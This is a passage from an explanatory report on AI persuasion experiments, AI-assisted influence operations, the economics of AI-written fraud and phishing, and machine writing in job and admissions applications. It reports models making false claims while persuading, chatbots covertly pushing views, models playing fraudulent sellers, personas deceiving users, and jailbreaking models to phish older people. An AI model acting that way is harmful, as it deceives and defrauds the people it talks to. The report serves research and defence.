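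Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of a model that combined every persuasive feature. It would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, with six or seven inaccurate (30%), compared with an average of 5.6 claims, with about one inaccurate (16%).

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the text more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model told to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence and starts adding false claims. Whatever the cause, someone who only wants to win an argument with a model's help may spread falsehoods unintentionally.

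Telling a model to pile up facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) copied that instruction word for word in the first of two survey experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. It made little difference overall, and it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

### Models against human persuaders

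A good human advocate might move people as much as a model that shifts them 9 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

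| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

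The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, so its advantage seems to come mainly from volume.

Participants rated the slowed AI as more human than the fast one. To make a fake persona pass for an ordinary citizen, the operator of a covert campaign would therefore probably have to make the AI write at roughly human length and speed. The operator would still save on wages, but would give up much of what makes a model more persuasive than a skilled person.

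Participants were also poor judges of honesty. Whether they felt the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

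Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos. A video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at American state colleges by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. But the videos lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so some of the difference may reflect the time people spent on the subject.

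Chatbots can also change people's views of candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### Fading effects and scarce attention

In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The comparison with human persuaders had a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated the same issues again five to ten months later. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants who got a new chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, showed no remaining effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

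A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation of about 14 minutes is still notable. That it lasted makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But they had agreed to take part, were paid and had nothing else on the screen. Someone scrolling through social media can skip a political post in a second, and most posts are closer to the short message in the first study than to a conversation.

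In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change the political views of people who use it for their own purposes. They built a working chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it regularly. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, it argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some users of the unmodified chatbot had a single openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

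The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. This was equivalent to changing support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point for the hidden campaign and 21 for the open conversation. The hidden campaign's effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

Part of the reason is that the chance to persuade seldom arose. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. That was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service because exposure was so low. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, they divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who received it, 51 percentage points:

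0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still about a fifth of 0.36, so the arguments people did see were weak as well as rare. The sentences naming the policy typically totaled 54 words in a hidden-campaign conversation and 212 in the open one. People who gave the chatbot more chances to argue saw more of its arguments but did not change their views any more than others did.

Users of the altered chatbot were also somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues describe a more obvious case from May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and the press quickly reported it.

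The experiment does not set an upper limit on how persuasive a model could be, because its instructions were deliberately restrained and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just telling it to. But the researchers chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it connects to everyday talk about jobs and money. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the service, so a hidden campaign on a subject like that would have had even fewer chances to raise it, and firmer opinions to change.

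### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

Unlike an experiment, an influence operation has to find its own audience. Investigators describe how far an operation spreads using the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. In the cases below, Category Two operations used several platforms but didn't spread beyond their own accounts and outlets. Category Three operations appeared on a wider set of channels, and the Category Four operation appeared on the radio and in local news. The highest categories require broad public attention or an effect on policy.

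Anthropic describes nine operations that used Claude in its September 2026 report, and rates eight of them.

| Operation | What the model helped to make | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous | One |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, and a fake news site | Two |
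| Iranian opposition in exile | An imitation of a real activist, and material for social media | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, personas and posts in six languages | Three |
| Campaign for the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts, and ghostwritten UN testimony | Three |
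| Central African radio | Scripts and posts for daily broadcasts | Four |
| Russian state-media desks | Articles, captions and voice-over scripts | Not rated |

The Bangladeshi case shows how much one person can now produce. The operator, based in a rural district, wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 picture descriptions at a time. Anthropic found about 100 batches' worth of this material. The operator used 29 Claude accounts and turned the results into videos and livestreams for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms but no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

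The operator in Kenya had decided before using Claude to praise a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and to portray the opposition as falling apart. The operator used Claude to make the posts varied and natural in tone. The same person advertised shops with the same method, so this looks like ordinary marketing applied to politics. Anthropic found no sign that the posts influenced anyone outside the network.

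The Malaysian platform, which a technology company in Istanbul sold access to, was more elaborate and combined the fake accounts with census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official's account, and someone had asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister. Anthropic could not verify the counts because they came from the operator's own software. A client who pays for a campaign like this may see high view counts without having reached many voters.

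Staff and contractors used Claude to turn news reports, polls and Telegram posts into finished copy for Russian outlets such as Sputnik and RT, which already had audiences. One former editor-in-chief spread false claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 parliamentary election. One post that matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and other text was read on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output involved Claude, and view counts don't measure how much the outlets would have produced without it.

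The Central African operation also used an established outlet. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to write material for a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded in 2017. Listeners heard what sounded like local journalism. Claude also drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation received the highest rating in the report, and that rating depended on a transmitter that the operators had controlled for years.

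An operation with a low rating can still do considerable harm. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an imitation. The group also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The operation was rated only Category Two because the scale measures reach. But a person in Iran who confides in an impostor may be in real danger, even if nobody else sees the exchange. The imitation also let the operators pose as someone their targets knew, whereas the persuader in the experiments was always a stranger.

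The ratings are also rough because an operation can move to a higher category by appearing on more channels, which doesn't show that more people believed it. The Bangladeshi operation ranks above the French network of 70 sites, though Anthropic saw little sign of a real audience for either.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two further campaigns, both probably from China. In one, people apparently working for a private Chinese company posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. In the other, accounts attacked American tariffs and technology policy. They belonged to a network that also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI rated the second campaign Category One and found that neither gained much genuine engagement. The company is not neutral about campaigns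 against data centres and ChatGPT, but that gave it more reason to exaggerate the threat than to play it down.

Still, the two companies' cases can't establish that influence operations generally fail. Providers often close the accounts before a campaign can grow, and they can't track the material after publication. They also see only their own services, so both reports probably miss the most careful operators. OpenAI reports that Chinese operators favour running open-weight models on their own machines.

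### Is supply the bottleneck?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the widespread fears of AI-generated misinformation that followed ChatGPT's release were overblown. They examine the claims that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized. On quantity, they argue that supply was never the main limit, because anyone who wanted false stories in 2023 could already find plenty. In their view, more false stories would matter only if people wanted more or if someone found a better way to reach an audience with them.

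The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, a summary of a paper, notes that polished writing can make it harder for a writer to seem authentic. Better personalised text does not improve the systems that decide who sees a message, and most recipients pay little attention to the message anyway.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) revisited the question after the 2024 elections. They concluded that the predicted outsized effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

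Some of the sceptics' arguments have held up well. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that tailoring had a small benefit, as the sceptics would have predicted, and most of the operations in the table produced plenty of text but reached few readers. The argument about quality has held up less well, because in 2023 it mostly concerned articles and posts. Experiments since then show that a conversation can answer each objection as it comes up, which an article can't.

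The strongest warnings are about models that operate the accounts as well as write the posts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision, and can work across several platforms. One person could run thousands of such personas. The researchers worry more about false consensus than about any single argument. People take cues from what others seem to think, so a community might shift its views if many apparently independent members, active for months, all favour the same position.

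Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge the weak record of earlier campaigns. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, constraints that AI could remove. They also warn of harms that do not require a large audience, such as relentlessly abusing a journalist until they leave public life, or filling the web with propaganda so that future models are trained on it.

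*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) applies the idea of AI swarms to Mali and Ethiopia. It describes swarms as plausible in the near future, with their full capabilities still emerging. A shortage of training data in local languages may hold back fully automated campaigns there.

The two sides disagree mainly about why earlier operations failed. If they lacked labour, cheap agents solve the problem, but if people ignored them, a thousand more accounts will mostly interact with each other, as the Malaysian ones seem to have done. The cases from 2025 and 2026 favour the second explanation, because several had abundant automated labour and still found few readers. In the most worrying kind of campaign, agents would spend a year as helpful members of a real community before saying anything political. None of these cases clearly tested that approach, which would also be hard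 to find.

Simon's concern has also shifted. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon still thinks AI is unlikely to change election results much in the near future, but warns of a steady loss of trust in institutions. Neither the persuasion experiments nor the Breakout Scale would detect such a loss.

### How strong effects and weak reach fit together

The experiments measure what happens to a person once a conversation is under way. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have that conversation and how much of the effect stays with them:

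average shift = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

If an operation got 1% of a country's voters into a full conversation like those in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, an immediate effect of 12.9 points on each voter would move the national average by about 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. After five to ten months, when 1.9 points of the effect remained, the shift would be about 0.02 points. Even 1% is ambitious, because in a country with 50 million voters it means half a million conversations of around 14 minutes each, and most of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI describe struggled to get people to look at a post.

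A small average shift in opinion can still matter in a close election, particularly if the people who change their minds live where the race is tight. Even a shift that later fades may be enough if the vote takes place in the same week as the conversation.

The reach of machine-written persuasion could also change. Fake accounts have to win an audience, but the main chatbots together already have more than a billion users. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics or social issues more broadly. In those conversations, the user has raised the subject and is paying attention, conditions that the experiments create artificially. If more people come to ask chatbots how to vote, the companies running them will have more influence than any of the operations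 in the table, whether or not they try to use it.

Someone who wants to deceive one particular person does not need an audience. The operators who impersonated the Iranian activist needed only a few of his contacts to reply.

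## Does machine-written text make fraud pay better?

Machine-written text probably makes fraud more profitable, mainly because it cuts the cost of talking to people who will never pay. In a 2026 trial on university staff, phishing emails personalised by models got fewer than half as many clicks as hand-written ones, but each click cost far less. Criminals already use models to translate messages, run fake personas and keep conversations going. It is unknown how much extra money this earns them.

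### What fraud needs from language

A fraudster has to get a stranger's attention, stir up emotion and then ask for money. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) calls these steps the ping, the zing and the sting.

The first message in a fraud has to be credible enough for someone to respond. In phishing, one click or one password may be all the criminal wants, so the first message can be the whole fraud. Phishing is also a common first step in breaking into an organisation's computers. Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to the recipient.

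Other frauds depend on a long conversation with the victim. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance, then steers the victim towards a fake investment platform. The scammer has to write in the victim's own language and keep the persona's job, family and way of writing consistent from day to day.

Fraud has mostly relied on human labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, using playbooks and ready-made dialogue. The other 13% managed the operation and took the money. Most of the work was text, so a cheaper source of text could lower the cost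 of running the fraud.

### The cost of a wasted conversation

Most people a scammer contacts will never pay. In *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research showed that the cost of talking to these people can decide whether a fraud makes money. In Herley's model,

profit per contact = d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C

Here d is the share of contacts whom the scammer could defraud. The scammer pursues a share t of those people and a share f of everyone else. G is the gain from each victim, and C is the cost of a conversation that yields nothing.

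Suppose, with invented figures, that one contact in 1,000 is a potential victim (d = 0.001) and that the scammer pursues all of these (t = 1) and a fifth of the others (f = 0.2). Each victim loses $2,000, so the scammer's income is $2 per contact. If each wasted conversation takes $20 of a worker's time, wasted conversations (the second half of the formula) cost about $4 per contact, and the scammer loses about $2 per contact. If each costs $0.50 instead, the total falls to about 10 cents per contact, and the scammer earns about $1.90.

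The model also explains why a scammer might open with a far-fetched story, the question in Herley's title. Such a story puts off nearly everyone except the most trusting, which saves the scammer from long conversations with doubters. Suppose it halves t to 0.5 but cuts f to 0.02. With $20 conversations, the scammer now makes about 60 cents per contact instead of losing $2. With $0.50 conversations, the far-fetched story earns about 99 cents, much less than the $1.90 from a credible one. Cheap conversation therefore removes a reason to tell far-fetched stories, and people who rely on them as a warning sign may see fewer.

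Cheaper conversations also widen the range of people worth targeting. With the original values of t and f, the scammer breaks even at $20 a conversation if about one contact in 500 is a potential victim. At $0.50, one in 20,000 is enough. Targeting speakers of a small language, or professionals who seldom fall for scams, might not have been profitable with human workers but could be with a model.

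The formula leaves out advertising, phone numbers, fake accounts and moving stolen money, all of which still cost money when a language model writes the text. It also treats d and G as fixed. If cheap text draws in more scammers, they will compete for the same victims, and some of those victims will become more careful.

Cheap conversation also weakens scambaiting, in which people pose as victims to waste scammers' time. In the model, scambaiting raises f. If f rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a scammer whose conversations cost $20 each loses about $6 per contact instead of about $2, while one whose conversations cost $0.50 still makes $1.80, down from $1.90. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a contest in which both sides use AI agents, and the scammers' agents try to screen out decoys. The defenders mainly want information, especially details of the bank accounts that receive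 stolen money. Scammers reveal these details only late in a conversation, so a decoy has to get past the screening to obtain them.

### Phishing trials

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of a fully automated attack, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. A program built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for each target, wrote a profile, and then composed and sent an email. Fifty-four percent of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. The figure was 56% when a person could correct the program's work, and 12% for ordinary spam.

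Each group had only about 25 people, so the tie between the program and the experts is weak evidence that they were equally good. A real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction could easily have produced a tie. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the program could mention each person's own research. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so its later date does not mean it tested newer models.

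The difference in cost was much clearer. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, while the program cost about 4 cents per email. They estimated profits for a scammer who could otherwise earn a typical Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. If 2.35% of clicks led to a payment, at an average of $136, using the program would earn about $95 per hour of human time after subtracting that wage, while having experts write the emails by hand would lose $2 per hour.

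Those profit estimates depend on generous assumptions. The 2.35% is a typical conversion rate in legitimate online marketing, and the calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money. Building the program also takes time, which the researchers valued at about $16,000. To recover that cost, a scammer would have to target about 10,000 people at the 2.35% rate, or about 54,000 at 0.6%, the lowest rate the researchers considered. The saving is therefore greatest for large operations, unless somebody sells the finished tool to small ones.

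People often worry about fraud against older people, but there is less evidence about it. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 machine-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment. The test included no human-written emails, so it shows that machine-written phishing can fool older people, but not that it fools more of them than human-written phishing does. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

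The largest of these trials involved 7,741 staff at a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only email addresses. Their program searched for each address, read the first five results, and used open-weight models to write a profile and an email. The models ran on the researchers' own machines, so no model provider could have seen this happening. For comparison, an experienced security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each.

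| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

The researchers give the second figure as 10.0%, which counts emails that never arrived.

A criminal might choose the models even though the human writer's emails succeeded more than twice as often, because the models' clicks were roughly nine times cheaper. A machine-personalised email cost about 3 cents, or around 30 cents per click. A human-written one took seven minutes, which costs 64 cents at the Russian wage above, or about $2.60 per click. With a single valuable target, a criminal would still do better to write the email by hand.

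In the study by Czybik and colleagues, an average of about 6% of people with information online clicked on the generic emails, and personalisation raised that rate by about three-quarters. They conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but their comparison overstates the effect because the personalised emails went only to people with information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any.

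More information about a recipient did not make the models' emails more effective. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked, compared with more than 12% in each of the other two groups. The emails reused slightly less of a long profile than of a short one. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unexpected invitations.

The staff had received a warning about a phishing exercise a week before the emails began, which probably lowered the click rates. The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, so more of them arrived than a criminal could expect. A click on a conference invitation is also several steps away from a theft.

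The trials gave different results on whether models match human experts, but the tasks also differed. In the 2024 trial, the human experts wrote one message for everybody, and the program used some of the best models then available. In the German trial, the human wrote to each person individually, and the researchers deliberately used simple methods and models that a criminal could run privately. They describe their result as a lower bound, and someone with the strongest current models could probably do better.

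### Can a model hold a long conversation?

Gressel and colleagues also tested the trust-building stage of romance-baiting. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers kept the conversations platonic and asked the volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

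Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the agent and four (18%) for the human. They also gave the agent higher trust scores and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was a machine, but an ordinary excuse usually reassured them. For example, when the agent forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its excuse of a bad memory.

The difference in installations was only six people. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some volunteers may just have found the agent's app more useful. The human partners were also university staff doing this as part of their jobs, not practised criminals working under threat. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than transferring savings. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can keep up a persona for a week with people who do not expect a machine, but weaker evidence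 that it would outperform a real scammer.

By then, real scammers were already using models. All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in drafts to improve the tone, translated messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, or gave the model the chat history and asked for the next reply. None described a fully automated scam. Senior staff still handled the stage at which victims hand over their money, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

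The insiders also said bosses had not automated more because trafficked labour still cost less than a model. The very low costs in the phishing trials were for emails, each of which is one short piece of text. A friendship may take thousands of messages, and the model has to reprocess some of the earlier conversation for each reply. Workers under threat also bear much of the cost of their own labour, so bosses save little by replacing them. A small group without such a workforce has more to gain from a model.

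Short frauds now cost very little to run. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, tested a common marketplace scam in which a seller offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. In each of 1,200 simulated chats, one of ten models was asked to play both seller and buyer, and 737 chats (61%) ended with the buyer paying. Eight models played the seller almost every time. Grok always refused, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to wait for payment until delivery.

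Three of the four types of buyer paid in about nine out of ten chats in which the seller went along with the fraud. The fourth, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found, paid in 21%. Some sellers convinced even this buyer by inventing a name and telephone number, so asking for such details in a chat is poor protection.

These rates can't predict how people would behave, because the buyers were programs instructed to want the furniture and told they were in a simulation. The costs are more informative. Running both sides of all the chats cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per chat. If a real scammer collected a $35 part payment, one success in about 2,300 chats would cover the cost of the models. The scammer would still need a listing, an account that the marketplace did not close, and somewhere to receive the money.

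### Dating apps, fake lawyers and investment clubs

The largest known example of automated conversation in this area is a network of more than 20 dating apps, which Anthropic linked to a studio in China. The studio advertised the service as entirely human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. Writing that many by hand would take about 280 people, each sending one message a minute for ten hours every day.

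The studio still needed gig workers, who were the real people behind about one profile in four. They could make a video call or follow a user on social media when the user wanted proof. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to tap. The apps also invented likes and profile visitors. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, because each looked like ordinary role-play.

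The payment system changed the economics in a way Herley's model doesn't cover. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and bought in-app coins for more, so a conversation could earn money for as long as it lasted, even if it never led to a meeting. Unlike most influence operations, the studio already had an audience, because its users had come to the apps looking for someone to talk to. Anthropic does not report the studio's income, so the case shows how far one business could scale up deceptive conversation but not how profitable it was.

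OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two smaller operations, both very likely in Cambodia. The first, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", used social media adverts to draw Indonesian men to a fake dating service. A chatbot posing as a receptionist asked what kind of relationship they wanted and sent them to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed each man to complete a series of paid tasks, and invented extra fees at the end.

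OpenAI thinks Date Bait was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages to ChatGPT suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those figures, and the scammers had reason to impress their bosses. They used ChatGPT partly for routine office work, such as analysing accounts and translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

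The second operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six fake firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They also impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from victims, and asked it for American English or a lawyer's style. Individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, though here too the evidence comes mainly from the scammers.

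In both cases, the scammers used the model to write text and relied on other methods to reach people. OpenAI considers targeted adverts a key driver of engagement in Date Bait, and believes that how scammers reach people matters a great deal, however much AI they use.

Models can also write several sides of a conversation. In a case from October 2025, targets who joined a WhatsApp investment group by invitation saw half a dozen members who appeared to be discussing trades with an expert. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole discussion from Chinese at once. A newcomer would have seen seemingly independent investors agreeing with each other, which is more reassuring than a promise from a single stranger.

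### Sloppy emails and rising losses

A December 2026 account from the security company Proofpoint is less alarming. *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (Proofpoint, 2026) contrasts warnings that AI makes criminals better at deceiving people by email with a "much sloppier" reality. Proofpoint sells email security, so it would gain more from frightening customers than from playing down attackers' skill, but it also benefits if attacks seem easy to recognise. Its evidence concerns email campaigns, while the dating apps and Date Bait relied on long private chats that an email filter would not scan.

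Sloppy fraud can still be profitable. In the invented example above, a far-fetched story earned about 99 cents per contact when conversations cost $0.50, though a credible story would have earned more. Proofpoint's finding is good reason to doubt that AI has turned most email criminals into expert writers, but it doesn't show whether they now make more money.

OpenAI's findings from 2025 are similar. Most of the scammers it had banned were fitting AI into their existing methods, mainly for translation, messages and social media posts. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to carry them out. Potential victims have the same tools, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so. The ratio doesn't measure the balance of benefit and harm, because one request from a scammer may produce a message for hundreds of targets.

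Heiding and Lermen cite FBI data in which Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. More than 147,000 people were affected, losing an average of about $33,000 each. They also cite the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which found that reports of high-loss impersonation scams in this age group more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024.

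None of these figures separates frauds that used a language model from frauds that did not, and victims usually can't tell who or what wrote the messages. The timing doesn't isolate AI's effect either, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, more than halfway through the period in which the impersonation reports quadrupled. The FBI's count of phishing complaints, which Heiding and colleagues put at about 115,000 in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, also covers a period that began well before ChatGPT's release. Online payments, cryptocurrency and the growth of scam compounds could all have raised losses without language models, and changes in how many victims report fraud would also affect the totals.

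Comparing fraud losses across languages might reveal more. Translation is one of the most common uses in all these accounts, and it should help scammers most where few of them speak the local language. If losses in those countries had risen faster since 2022 than in English-speaking ones, language models would be a likely cause.

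## What happens to institutions that must read and trust what people send them?

Universities, journals, employers and software projects often judge strangers by what they write. Language models have made writing so easy that these readers can learn less about a writer from the text, and many of them now have more to read. Bans have not stopped people from using models, though a ban did reduce their use in one large experiment. Checking a claim directly helps when it is possible, but it also takes time.

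### Effort as evidence

A costly action can reveal something about the person who takes it, an idea that economists call signalling. Suppose, with invented figures, that a carefully tailored application is worth $10 to a freelance programmer in better chances of getting a job. A programmer who understands the job needs $5 worth of time to write one, while a programmer who doesn't needs $20 worth. Only the first will bother, so an employer can treat a tailored application as a sign of ability. This works as long as

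cost to an able writer < gain from writing < cost to a weak writer

A language model cuts both costs to a few cents. Both programmers then send tailored applications, and the employer can't tell them apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on Freelancer.com, where clients post coding jobs and programmers reply with a short proposal and a price. They used a model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering a bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Clients had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the programmer would complete the job.

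Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted success, and clients were willing to pay much less for it. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, better tailoring was even associated with less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. Clients hired the ablest fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation on the site and other visible facts could not replace the written signal, since they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The total loss was only about 1% of the value that clients and programmers together got from the market, partly because programmers no longer spent time on proposals and the less able ones whom clients hired tended to have lower costs. The simulation assumes that proposals become worthless as evidence, so it describes the extreme case.

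The site itself supplied the writing tool, so this happened without anyone cheating. Honest use of a model can make a signal as useless as dishonest use can.

### Admissions essays

Universities have tried to keep application essays informative by banning AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Applicants wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023, the statement also ruled out generative AI.

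The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it, and counted only essays it classed as AI-written with high confidence. In the years before ChatGPT, this method flagged fewer than 1% of applicants, so false alarms were rare. After that, the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose by about 20 percentage points a year, reaching 56% in 2025 (69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones). Actual use was probably higher, because the count excludes essays that a model only partly wrote and any machine-written essays that the detector missed.

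The essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. By 2025 these gains were roughly twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. Even so, the programme admitted AI users less often. The raw difference was 7.7 percentage points for each flagged essay, but most of it came from other differences between the applicants. After adjusting for about 400 measures, including grades, test scores, work experience and recommendation letters, Isley and colleagues estimated a penalty of 1.5 points per essay. AI users submitted an average of 2.32 flagged essays, so the typical penalty was

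2.32 × 1.5 ≈ 3.5 percentage points

When the researchers also adjusted for the quality of the essays, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical user. Better essays help an applicant, so the first estimate understated the penalty. Both estimates combine the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, and the effect for 2023 alone was small enough to be due to chance. Differences between the groups that the researchers could not measure may also explain part of the gap.

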